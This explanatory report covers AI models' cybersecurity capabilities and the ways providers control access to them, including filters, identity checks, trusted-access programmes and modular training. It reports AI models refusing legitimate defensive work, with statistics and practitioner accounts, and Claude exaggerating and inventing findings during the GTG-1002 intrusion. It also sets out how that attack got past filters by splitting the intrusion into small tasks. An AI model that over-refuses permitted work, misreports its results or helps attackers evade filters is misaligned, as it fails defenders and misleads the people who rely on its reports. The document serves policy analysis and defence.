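The three open-weight models in the test, which anyone can download and run, refused between zero and ten of 1,290 requests. An attacker blocked by a commercial filter can switch to one of these models, which weakens the case for strict filters wherever the open models are good enough for the attack.

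### An attack in small pieces

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that used Claude Code to break into organizations' systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

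The operators posed as employees of security firms doing defensive tests, and they gave Claude tasks that looked legitimate one at a time.

Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work by itself. Anthropic based this estimate on the volume and timing of requests, which peaked at several per second. It could see only the group's use of Claude, so it may have missed other work. In one sequence in the report, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw, writing an exploit and using it, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Claude also hindered the operators by exaggerating its findings and sometimes inventing them, including credentials that didn't work.

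Anthropic didn't detect the campaign from individual requests soon enough to prevent it. It says the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection. Over the next ten days it mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities. Afterwards it improved its cyber classifiers and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks early.

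Content scoring can miss an attack that is split across several requests, even when every score is right. If a policy refuses any request that would complete more than a third of an attack, a user could still complete the whole attack through ten requests that each complete a tenth. Linder and colleagues interpret GTG-1002 this way and call their own framework necessary but not sufficient. They want providers to add controls that assess a user's requests together.

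Looking across requests would catch more attacks, but it wouldn't always distinguish them from real penetration tests, which also involve scanning, finding flaws, exploiting them and moving deeper into the network. GTG-1002 relied mainly on open-source tools that professional testers use. A provider that reassembled the whole sequence would still have needed to know whether the targets had agreed to a test. The scale was suspicious, but a large testing firm might also work for many clients at once.

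### Claims of permission

*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 135 pairs of office tasks at a fictional consulting firm, such as emailing a client's contact list to a colleague. Both requests in a pair have the same wording and files, but only one comes from a person authorized to make it. A model passes only if it carries out the authorized request and declines the other.

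When the ten models in the test got no information about authorization, they passed 5.8% of pairs. The two requests in each pair then looked identical, so the models could pass only by chance. A model that refused at random with probability p would pass with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%. In 55% of pairs, the models carried out both requests.

Siu and colleagues then told the models who had written each document and what the user was allowed to do. The pass rate rose to 49%. Adding a hypothetical check that blocked every unauthorized action raised the rate only to 63%, because the models still failed to complete 37% of the authorized actions. When they gave a reason, it was most often that the material was sensitive, such as personnel records. So the models often kept judging the content even after being told that the user had permission. The tasks were not cyberattacks, which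 models may handle differently, but the hired tester could plausibly have the same problem.

In an ordinary chat, the user is usually the only source of information about permission. According to *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026), a model told "I am your developer" can correctly reply that it has no way to verify this. The paper also describes a model that accepted the claim and began describing its hidden settings and the cloud servers it supposedly ran on, although it was running on a Windows computer. It still refused to reveal passwords, network addresses and other secrets. Accepting the false identity made this model less truthful about itself but didn't lead it to grant the user new powers.

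A provider shouldn't reward claims of permission, as a short calculation shows. Let t be the share of legitimate testers who mention their permission, and a the share of attackers who pretend to have it. The claim multiplies the odds that the sender is legitimate by t/a. If it reliably unlocks help, attackers will learn to include it, and a will approach 1. The ratio then falls to about t, which can't be more than 1, so the claim is either no evidence that the sender is legitimate or slight evidence against it.

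Campbell and colleagues found that models did seem to count it against people. They analysed 2,390 exchanges in which students asked a model for help during the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams in the United States defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request was defensive and the attacks were authorized, so ideally the models would have refused none of them.

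The models refused 12.2% of requests overall. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, OpenAI's GPT-4o 10.2% and Meta's Llama 3.3 6.6%. The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", compared with 11.2% of the rest. They refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system (closing off its weak points), 34.3% of those about analysing malware and none about reading logs. The models date from 2024, so these figures don't describe current systems.

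The models refused 21.8% of requests in which a student mentioned the competition, said they were on the defending team or otherwise signalled permission, and 11.6% of requests without such a signal. Students who signalled permission may have been asking for riskier things, so Campbell and colleagues had a model rewrite these prompts to remove the signal. The refusal rate fell to 13.7%. The researchers suggest that the models had learned to associate claims of authorization with jailbreaks, or that the claims drew attention to how sensitive the request was.

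The direction of this result is more believable than its size. The researchers detected refusals by searching for set phrases, including "could be used for", which can easily appear in a helpful answer. In a sample that people also checked, this method counted 50% of answers as refusals, while the human judges counted 35%. According to the paper, the researchers rewrote prompts that had been refused, and some of those might have succeeded on a second try without any change. The most striking figure is a 50% refusal rate for requests with both a signal of permission and an attack-related word, but the published percentages suggest that it is based on about ten exchanges.

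An honest tester who explains the job to a newer model could get more help, less help or no change, depending on the model. Saebo and colleagues opened requests with a claim that the user was a student, a company's security engineer, a penetration tester working for a client or a researcher testing AI models. Three of the five models they tried barely changed their behaviour. Claude Opus 5.5 became more cautious, answering between 37.0% and 50.7% of safe requests depending on the claim, down from 53.4% with none. GPT-5.6 Terra became more willing to help with risky requests, refusing 20.8% of them with one of the claims, down from 54.5% with none.

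### Defenders who were turned away

Many security workers published complaints about blocked work in 2026. These anecdotes illustrate what a wrong refusal looks like to the person who gets one. They can't be used to estimate how often filters go wrong, because people whose requests went through had little reason to write about it.

The practitioner who later got Claude to write ransomware first hit a block while researching new configuration options in git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in their own project. Claude Code found a flaw with a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer could have applied for an exemption from the safeguards, but objected to waiting days for an answer, sending in an identity document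 and giving up an exemption from data retention, and added that criminals don't have to apply to anyone.

*Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (van de Meer, 2026), by a German security researcher, gives a more sympathetic account. A filter interrupted Opus 5.5 during a session in which van de Meer had no offensive purpose, and an older model took over. The same thing had happened several times during work on an ordinary bug in the FreeBSD operating system. The filters check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger them. Van de Meer still supports the restriction and would have been more worried without one.

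Complaints increased after Anthropic released Opus 4.7 that April. SC Media, summarizing coverage by The Register, reported that users filed more than 30 complaints that month on Claude Code's public issue tracker about blocks on seemingly harmless material, including exercises for teaching cybersecurity. Some users said the filter had ignored exemptions Anthropic had granted them. That is a small number of complaints for a widely used product, but most people whose requests are blocked probably don't file a report.

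Anthropic brought back its Fable 5 model in July with a stricter classifier. The company said the classifier blocked a jailbreak found by Amazon researchers in over 99% of cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Anthropic also conceded that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Luta Security, which quotes that admission, argues that defence consists mostly of such routine work. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research arm, calls the burden on defenders a "safety penalty" and advises security teams to track how often their models refuse.

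The most serious case came from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. After AI agents broke into its systems in July 2026, its staff tried to analyse the logs with leading commercial models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the providers' filters blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. The filters could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Staff instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on the company's own machines. They finished the analysis in hours, when it would normally have taken days, and did not have to send the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company.

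Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, concluded that American models shouldn't face limits on tasks that Chinese models handle freely. Hugging Face's experience supports the narrower point that the filters hindered a defender during an emergency. It can't settle whether to remove them, because nobody knows how many attackers the same filters stopped. Hugging Face's staff needed a way that week to prove to the providers who they were and whose logs they were reading.

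## Proposals to judge the user instead, 2023 to 2026

Banks have long had to find out who their customers are, because a transfer that launders drug money can look just like one that pays a supplier. From 2023, several proposals adapted the banks' methods to AI. The first dealt with customers who rent computing power, and later ones with people who use finished models.

### What a bank checks and what it watches

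The banks' rules are called "know your customer". Before a US bank opens an account, it must collect the customer's name, address and identification number, and a date of birth if the customer is a person. It must then verify enough of this to form a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is. It can examine a passport or a company's articles of incorporation, or compare the details with a credit agency's records. *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), also requires a check against government lists of terrorists and a plan for customers whose identity the bank can't verify. The bank must keep the identifying details for five years after the account closes.

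A company can hide the people behind it. *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule*, from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime agency, therefore tells banks to identify everyone who owns at least 25% of a corporate customer and someone who controls it. The bank must also understand what the customer wants the account for and use that to build a risk profile.

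The profile later helps the bank monitor the account. According to the eCFR, one ground for reporting a transaction is that this customer wouldn't normally be expected to make it and the bank can find no reasonable explanation. If a florist starts receiving large transfers from shell companies abroad, the bank can compare them with what the florist said at the start.

Much of this would work for an AI company. A check on owners would have hindered FIN7, the criminal group that set up fake security firms. Monitoring could expose the thief in the auth-01 example if the hired tester's account was suddenly used on a hospital's network at three in the morning.

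But bank customers mostly move their own money, so banks rarely have to ask whether someone else has agreed. Even a complete customer file on the outside tester would not show whether the owner of auth-01 had given permission.

### From bank accounts to computing power

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, wanted the US government to impose similar duties on cloud companies. They worried about who could train dangerous models. US export controls restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese organizations could still rent the same chips over the internet.

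Under their scheme, the checks would begin when a customer rented more than a set amount of computing power, initially about as much as it took to train GPT-4. The customer would hand over company documents, name its owners and describe its project in general terms. The cloud company would watch for use that didn't fit the description and report high-risk customers to the government. It could also cut off a customer at any time, which a chip exporter can't do after delivery.

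A customer's stated purpose is the hardest part to check. Cloud customers expect privacy, and some services technically prevent the provider from seeing what a customer is running. Egan and Heim suggest inferring the use from the number and type of chips and how the customer connects them. That might reveal that somebody is training a large model, but it couldn't distinguish an authorized test of auth-01 from an attack on it.

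Customers also learn to stay below thresholds. When US banks had to report daily transactions above $10,000, people began splitting their deposits, a practice called structuring that is now a crime. Egan and Heim expect some AI developers to split large projects in the same way, possibly across several cloud companies. The GTG-1002 hackers similarly split an intrusion into innocent-looking tasks for Claude.

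The banking precedent also suggests that such rules need enforcement and can be expensive to comply with. From 1972 to 1985, regulators didn't enforce the reporting rules and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule of this kind. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have made US cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a collection of AI policy documents, listed the rule as not enacted as of March 2025. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) revived the idea as part of a mechanism for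 pausing AI development, in which only approved users could rent enough computing power to train a frontier model. It describes know-your-customer rules as verifying a client's "identity and intent", which overstates what they do. A bank verifies identity, but it only records a client's stated purpose and later looks for conduct that contradicts it.

None of these schemes would cover a person who types a request into an existing model. Egan and Heim deliberately exclude the use of finished models, and they accept that less advanced models, which fall below their threshold, can already support some cyberattacks.

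### Matching capabilities to defenders

A plan published in June 2025, with support from the UK AI Security Institute, did address users. It proposed "differential access", in which developers deliberately give defenders better access to cyber capabilities than attackers get. It argued that developers had mostly asked how someone could misuse a capability, and had seldom asked which defenders could safely use it.

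The plan offers three approaches, which developers can mix:

| Approach | Suitable for | Who gets the capability | Checks on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote Access | Lower-risk capabilities | Everyone, with extra help for chosen defenders | Basic login, light monitoring |
| Manage Access | Medium-risk capabilities, and some higher-risk ones | Vetted defenders get more than the public | Identity checks that grow with the capability, usage tracking |
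| Deny by Default | The highest-risk capabilities | A few selected defenders | Background checks, contracts, constant monitoring |

Even under Deny by Default, developers should find some way to help defenders. If they withheld a capability from everyone, defenders would be unprepared for an attacker who built or stole something equivalent.

The approach depends on three things. The first is the model's capability, scored from 0 (no cyber skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). The developer should use the model's highest score in any area, so a model that scores 2 in one area and 5 in another counts as a 5.

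The developer also has to assess defenders on maturity and criticality. Maturity covers how well an organization protects itself and whether it has the staff to use AI tools. Criticality is how much else depends on it. Companies such as Microsoft and Amazon Web Services score high on both and are among the first to get access. Critical organizations with less expertise, such as many energy companies, also get access early, though they need help to use the tools. Independent security researchers generally come next, because they can find flaws that affect many other people.

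Finally, the developer needs a specific goal. "Reducing security flaws in open-source software" leaves too many candidates for access. If the aim is to catch flaws as programmers write code, access should go to those programmers and the makers of their tools. If the aim is to remove flaws from existing software, researchers who examine large amounts of code are a better choice.

In the plan's sample tiers, the most trusted organizations could use a model to automate plainly malicious operations. The middle tier could build proof-of-concept exploits but couldn't get a detailed plan for attacking a named target. Everyone else would get the ordinary safeguards. The criteria for the top tier are an organization's competence, importance and security against theft, and they don't require permission from the target.

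For the technical side, the plan divides the features a developer might restrict into three groups:

| Feature group | Examples | Effect of restricting it |
|---|---|---|
| General functionality | Number of requests, amount of text the model can consider at once, long-term memory, further training by the user | Weakens the model for all work, including defence |
| Cyber-specific capabilities | Security tools, the command line, calls to other agents, filters on particular kinds of request | Targets cyber risk more narrowly, but some controls need more research |
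| Features with little direct effect on cyber ability | Viewing the probabilities behind an answer, inspecting the model's internals | Little benefit for cybersecurity |

A developer can lift one of these restrictions when a defender shows a specific need, and restore it when the job is done. This part of the plan most resembles a testing contract, because the developer approves a particular piece of work as well as an organization.

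In one worked scenario, most users get a model that blocks requests for proof-of-concept exploits, while independent researchers, perhaps recruited through a bug bounty programme, can use the restricted features after passing an identity check at sign-up. They log in again each time they want these features and accept more detailed records of what they do. Tens of thousands of people might take part. The developer would need filters that recognize the restricted requests and resist jailbreaks, and the government might have to protect the developer from liability if an approved user caused harm.

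Applied to auth-01, this arrangement would help the hired tester, and the repeated logins might stop the thief, but the outside tester would probably qualify too.

The plan lists several weaknesses. Nobody had worked out in enough detail which AI-enabled attacks to expect, which made any particular restriction hard to justify. Security research also has a tradition of openness, and people with no institutional affiliation have made important contributions. Favouring some companies could raise competition problems. Monitoring is awkward because defenders handle their clients' secrets, and a developer that kept fewer records could attract customers from a more careful rival. Some security problems don't require AI, and ordinary measures such as stronger logins will remain valuable.

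Part of this thinking has since become standard in the industry. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, tells AI companies to weigh the benefits to defenders. By then, the first programmes to approve users were starting.

### Joining verified users to kinds of content

Differential access doesn't settle how software should decide, in the middle of a conversation, whether a particular verified user may have a particular answer. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes a method with four steps:

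1. Experts divide sensitive material into categories, by subject and level of risk.
2. They decide which credential each category requires.
3. While the model is answering, a classifier checks whether the answer falls into one of the categories.
4. If it does, the system looks up the user's credentials. It then releases the answer, releases it with extra logging, or refuses and tells the user which credential is missing.

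```
permit(user, answer) =
    answer is in no restricted category
    OR user holds the credential for the answer's category
```

Wybitul's examples come from biology. Anyone can get basic knowledge, but users need an identity check for gene-editing laboratory protocols and a biosafety certificate for questions about the surface proteins of viruses.

As with auth-01, the content of a request isn't enough to decide whether to allow it, because a vaccine researcher and someone building a weapon can ask the same question. If the provider relied on credentials alone, it would have to demand them for every question, however harmless, or give anyone who passed one check access to everything, so a biosafety certificate would also give access to exploits. Checking both content and credentials limits each credential to the subject it concerns.

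How much the method burdens honest users depends on where a provider uses it. If the provider asks for credentials only where it would otherwise refuse, honest users are no worse off, because they can either accept the refusal as before or get verified. Wybitul calls this a strict improvement, provided that the checks keep out the overwhelming majority of attackers.

The method burdens legitimate users more when it is used against attackers who split a harmful request into ordinary questions, because the provider then has to restrict help that is currently open to everyone. This might be tolerable in biology. Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. The share would probably be much higher for cybersecurity, because attacks involve tasks such as scanning a network and looking for bugs in code, which administrators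 and programmers do every day.

### Bought, stolen and missing credentials

How much a credential proves depends on who can get one. If v is the share of legitimate requesters who can get verified and w is the share of attackers who can, verification multiplies the odds that a requester is legitimate by v/w, as in the earlier calculation for typed claims of permission.

Suppose that legitimate requesters and attackers are equally common, and that 90% of legitimate requesters and 1% of attackers get verified. The odds that a verified requester is legitimate are then 90 to 1. If a black market in approved accounts raises the share of attackers with verified access to 10%, the odds drop to 9 to 1. Under the earlier rule for when to refuse, the first odds justify helping as long as the harm from one attacker is less than 90 times the benefit to one legitimate requester. The second odds justify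 it only up to 9 times. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how quickly the case for helping weakens as more attackers get verified access.

A credential is still better evidence than a typed claim, but how much better depends on the credential. Wybitul estimates that an identity check costs under $2 per user and expects it mainly to deter misuse and leave a trail for investigators. If a gang pays a stranger to verify an account, the trail leads to the stranger instead of the gang. A front company can present genuine registration papers, and Egan and Heim report that shell companies have caused trouble for FinCEN too. The attackers who pass these checks may also be the better organized ones, who can do the most damage.

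Stronger logins help prevent account theft. The differential access plan suggests physical security keys and, for the riskiest models, terminals inside controlled buildings. These measures do little to stop an approved user from selling access, so the provider would still need to monitor the account's activity.

Verification can also exclude legitimate defenders who lack credentials. If only 30% of legitimate requesters can get verified, the other 70% are no better off, however well the system keeps attackers out. Wybitul acknowledges that some certificates don't exist in every country, and suggests working with regional authorities and reviewing some applicants by hand. Verification may be harder in cybersecurity than in biology, because many capable testers are self-taught and hold no official licence.

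Under the differential access plan, an organization's eligibility would depend partly on its audits, certifications and compliance records, which are easier for a large company to produce. Ties to adversarial countries would count against an applicant. Schools and water utilities are frequent targets and often can't afford even basic security tools. The plan would reach them indirectly, by giving the capability to security firms with many small clients or by having the model's owner run tests as a service. This could help a water utility but not an independent researcher whose country issues no recognized certificate.

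Manual review could help that researcher but would cause a delay. Hugging Face's staff, who needed to analyse an intrusion at once, would have had to get approval beforehand. A bank can sometimes save time by relying on another bank's check, but only if the other bank is supervised by a federal regulator and certifies its compliance every year. AI companies would need similar assurance to accept each other's approvals safely. Each extra check also adds to the information linking a named person to their questions, which Wybitul recognizes as a surveillance risk.

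### Building the tier into the model

A filter leaves the dangerous capability inside the model, where a sophisticated enough jailbreak may reach it. A provider could avoid this by training a separate model for each tier and leaving the restricted material out of its training data. This approach, called data filtering, is very expensive because every combination of permissions needs its own training run.

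Wybitul sketched but had not tested a cheaper alternative, a single model that keeps each restricted subject in its own removable part. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) built and tested a similar system called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules).

A language model consists of many layers, and each layer contains a block of adjustable numbers, or parameters, that holds part of what the model has learned. GRAM keeps this main block, the core, and adds a much smaller module for each restricted subject. The layer adds up the results from whichever parts are switched on:

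```
output = core(input) + m1 × virology(input) + m2 × cyber(input) + ...

each m is 1 (module on) or 0 (module off)
```

During training, a label on each batch of text controls which parts of the model learn from it. The core and the cyber module process cybersecurity text together. The module learns from every such batch, but the core learns from only some of them, about half in the main experiment. The core learns from every batch of general text, and in about a fifth of those batches a randomly chosen module is also on, so that the core works properly with or without modules. Most of the specialized knowledge ends up in the modules, and the provider can remove a subject by setting its m to 0.

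The main experiment used a model with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, computer code and scientific papers. The training data also included about 40 million tokens from each of four restricted domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private software.

Roland and colleagues compared each version with an ordinary model trained on everything. The score is the fraction of its training that the ordinary model needed to predict text as well as the version did. A score of 1 matches the finished ordinary model, and 0.6 matches it 60% of the way through training. The ideal is at least 1 on permitted subjects and 0 on removed ones.

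GRAM scored about the same as five separately filtered models on both permitted and removed domains, with a fifth of the training. The researchers also tried MaxEnt, an "unlearning" method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted subject.

They then played the part of an attacker who has a copy of the model and retrains it to recover what is missing. For each removed domain they used about half a million tokens, or 1.3% of that domain's original training text. This mostly reversed the unlearning, while GRAM resisted about as well as data filtering did. A smaller experiment on children's stories, with topics such as alien encounters in place of dangerous subjects, shows the same pattern in figures:

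| Method | Permitted topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The scores for removed topics look high because a model that has never read about aliens can still predict much of an alien story from its general knowledge of English. An attacker with more data or computing power would probably recover part of a removed capability, even from a filtered model.

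LoRA adapters are small add-ons that developers train after the core is finished. In the story experiment, they removed topics more thoroughly than GRAM, but the core performed worse. In the main experiment, they did about as well as GRAM. GRAM's four modules allow 16 combinations from one training run. GRAM did better when several subjects were on at once, because it kept its performance with all four modules active, while the adapters generally got worse when combined.

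GRAM also worked better than filtering or adapters when labels were missing, as some probably will be in real training data. In a test of a 400-million-parameter model with only half the data labelled, GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed domains, while filtering and adapters both scored 0.85 (lower is better). Roland and colleagues suspect that once a module has specialized in a subject, it absorbs most of what the model learns from similar unlabelled text, but they haven't confirmed this.

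The advantage for access control is that no prompt can switch on a module that the provider has switched off. But the provider still has to decide which users get the cyber module, and the thief using the hired tester's account would have access to it.

Roland and colleagues tested models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and removal became more effective as the models grew. But frontier models are far larger, and the two biggest sizes had only one run each. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM's score on the permitted domain was anomalous, which the researchers attribute to their training settings. They haven't tested the method in a commercial system or checked whether the separation persists through the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

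They also measured how well the models predicted text, not whether the models could write an exploit. The cybersecurity data consisted of academic papers on security, networking and operating systems, while the core learned from 2.4 billion tokens of ordinary code. A frontier model that programs well might still be able to find and exploit flaws with its cyber module turned off. Moving more programming knowledge into the module could prevent that, but everyone without approval would then get a model that is worse at programming.

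## Verified users, chosen partners and national limits, February to July 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic controlled access in 2026 without waiting for a way to build access tiers into a model. OpenAI began verifying defenders who applied for special access, and Anthropic chose which organizations could use its strongest model. In June the US government added a requirement based on nationality, which led Anthropic to switch off two models for all its customers for more than two weeks.

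### Open applications

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on February 5, alongside the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals who passed an automated identity check met fewer blocks on security work, and a limited number of organizations could get more permissive models. OpenAI still prohibited approved users from stealing data, making or deploying malware, and testing systems destructively or without authorization.

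In April OpenAI set out to expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. According to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), users who did more to prove that they were defenders could ask for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less security work. The model could also examine compiled software for flaws without the source code.

OpenAI preferred objective criteria, such as identity checks, that software could increasingly apply automatically. It said it didn't want to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at the company, told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers", according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*.

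In February OpenAI also expected that many companies would soon offer models with strong cyber skills, some of them open-weight. If attackers can get similar help from those models, turning defenders away harms the defenders and does little to prevent attacks.

The programme was less open in practice than this reasoning suggests. GPT-5.4-Cyber went first to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers, so OpenAI was still choosing among defenders. OpenAI also warned that it might restrict access for customers who wouldn't let it store their prompts, or who reached its models through another company's platform. In those cases it had less information about the user, the environment and the purpose of a request.

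### A chosen list

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on April 7, giving its partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives two main reasons for keeping the list short. The first was that Anthropic believed the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser and a 27-year-old one in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD. The second was that Anthropic wanted the makers of such software to fix its flaws before attackers had comparable models.

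The other reason was that Anthropic didn't yet have safeguards that could reliably block the model's most dangerous outputs. Anthropic planned to try new safeguards first on a less risky Claude Opus model.

By June the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic then added about 150 organizations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. The new organizations had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they got access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people.

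Choosing partners by the code they maintain partly settles whether their work is authorized. A company that makes a browser can permit attacks on its own browser, and anyone can look for flaws in an open-source program by running a copy on their own machine. But Anthropic also expected partners to do penetration testing. A security firm might do that on a client's systems, and its status as a partner wouldn't show that the client had agreed.

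A short list leaves out most defenders. Neither the owner of auth-01, the login server from the earlier examples, nor the hired tester would get Mythos Preview unless the owner were a very important company. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. If the number were only 200,000, a list of 200 would cover one in a thousand. The others would still benefit when partners fixed widely used software, but they couldn't use the model on their own code.

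| | Trusted Access for Cyber | Project Glasswing |
|---|---|---|
| Who got in | Individuals and organizations that applied and passed checks | Mostly organizations that Anthropic picked |
| Planned or actual size | Thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams | About 50 organizations in April, about 200 after June |
| Main basis | Verified identity and signs of defensive work | How much depends on the organization's software |
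| Main weakness | Can admit a real professional who has no permission from the target | Leaves out most defenders |

OpenAI and Anthropic differed less than their statements suggest, because they were restricting different things. Both took applications widely for lower-risk access and kept the riskiest access to a small group. OpenAI intended the first preview of its May model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to be more permissive than the ordinary GPT-5.5 but not much more capable. Anthropic was restricting a model that it considered a leap in capability. For its less dangerous Opus models, it planned a Cyber Verification Program to which security professionals could apply.

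### Attacking a live server

In May, OpenAI published *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), which uses two sample requests to explain its access levels. It presents them as illustrations of how the models respond, so they don't measure how often each model helps.

The first request was for a working exploit of a published flaw, with documentation, which a defender might use to check that a fix works. The default GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a tool to look for vulnerable versions. For a user with trusted access, the same model built a deliberately vulnerable server on the user's machine and an exploit to run against it.

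The second request was to try that exploit on a live target by running a harmless command there. GPT-5.5 refused even with trusted access, and offered instead to help check systems the user's organization owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber agreed to the original request.

| Request | GPT-5.5, default | GPT-5.5 with trusted access | GPT-5.5-Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build an exploit for a published flaw and test it locally | Refused | Helped | No response published |
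| Use the exploit on a live target | No response published | Refused | Helped |

Permission starts to matter when testing moves from a local server to a live target. The local server existed only for the demonstration, and the user controlled it. For the live target, the user supplied only a domain name, and nothing in the request or the model's published answer showed that the user owned the target or had a contract to test it.

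OpenAI says it combines the cyber model with stronger verification, monitoring and "approved-use scoping", so an approved customer might already have described the work. The published example includes no such description and doesn't show the model checking the domain against a list of permitted targets.

GPT-5.5-Cyber's plan began by building a list of targets from the domain. A company's domain can include machines that another firm runs, such as a payment service, so even an honest tester with valid permission for auth-01 could end up attacking a supplier's server. To avoid that, the model would need to check every machine against the tester's scope before attacking it.

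The example doesn't show the model breaking into anyone's live system. The only successful attack it reports was on the local test server.

OpenAI wrote that before it could responsibly widen access, it had to be surer of the user's identity, the target systems and the permission for the work. The identity check helps mainly with the first. Under OpenAI's contract terms for approved organizations, most customers must cover its losses, without the usual limits on their liability, if a third party brings a claim over use that broke the rules. That gives a company a good reason to check that its work is authorized, but it doesn't let OpenAI find out beforehand whether the company has done so.

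### A document and a selfie

For individuals, OpenAI's check uses a government identity document and signals such as the condition of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update. Willison (2026), a software developer's note on the April expansion, says that a company called Persona processes the photo of the document. Anthropic also uses Persona when it verifies users. Checks of this kind generally work as follows:

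1. The applicant photographs a physical document, such as a passport. Anthropic requires the applicant to have the original in hand.
2. The applicant may also have to take a live selfie with a phone or webcam.
3. The checking service looks for signs that the document is altered or out of date, and compares its portrait with the selfie. It can also compare the details with those on the account.
4. The AI company records the result and decides what the account may do.

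The selfie makes a stolen passport harder to use, because the thief's face has to match the photo. OpenAI lists a selfie that doesn't match the ID photo among the common reasons organizations fail verification for its API, along with expired documents, missing information, and scans submitted instead of the original document.

Passing the check is good evidence that someone who looks like the person on a genuine-looking document took part in it and connected it to the account. Biometric Update describes a more ambitious purpose, helping OpenAI determine whether an account belongs to a real user doing legitimate security work. A passport can help show that the user is real, but it doesn't list their employer, their clients or the servers they are allowed to attack.

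Passing an identity check also doesn't protect the account from later theft, so in June OpenAI began requiring phishing-resistant logins for its most permissive models. The check can do little more than confirm who someone is, and Anthropic says it uses verification data only for that purpose.

### Professionals who became extortionists

An American prosecution shows that a job in cybersecurity does not prove a person can be trusted. Ryan Goldberg, Kevin Martin and Angelo Martino all worked for firms that help companies respond to cyberattacks. In 2023 they carried out their own ransomware attacks, locking victims' data and demanding payment to release it.

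Their employers were real, unlike the front companies FIN7 set up. According to The Record's *Cyber incident responders who carried out ransomware attacks given 4-year sentences*, Goldberg worked for Sygnia, and Martin negotiated with ransomware gangs for DigitalMint. Martino was also a negotiator, and Martin became his coworker after the conspiracy began.

The three men got their ransomware from the criminal group ALPHV BlackCat, which took 20% of any ransom. One victim paid about $1.2 million in Bitcoin, according to the Department of Justice's *Two Americans Plead Guilty to Targeting Multiple U.S. Victims*. The men split the remaining 80% three ways, which comes to about $320,000 each.

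The Department of Justice's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced* says that BlackCat also paid Martino for confidential information about the negotiating positions of his employer's clients, which helped the gang extort as much as possible from five victims. Goldberg and Martin pleaded guilty in December 2025 and later each received four years in prison. In July 2026 a court sentenced Martino to 70 months.

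Suppose trusted access programmes had existed in 2023 and Goldberg had applied to one. His face would have matched his passport, Sygnia could truthfully have confirmed that he worked there, and he could have shown real experience of defending companies. None of these checks would have revealed what he was secretly doing to other companies.

A check on the targets could have worked better, because the companies he attacked had given him no permission. A ban on ransomware that applied even to approved users could also have worked better, if the filter enforced it. Neither would have caught Martino selling his clients' secrets, because he needed their information to do his job and could misuse it without breaking into anything.

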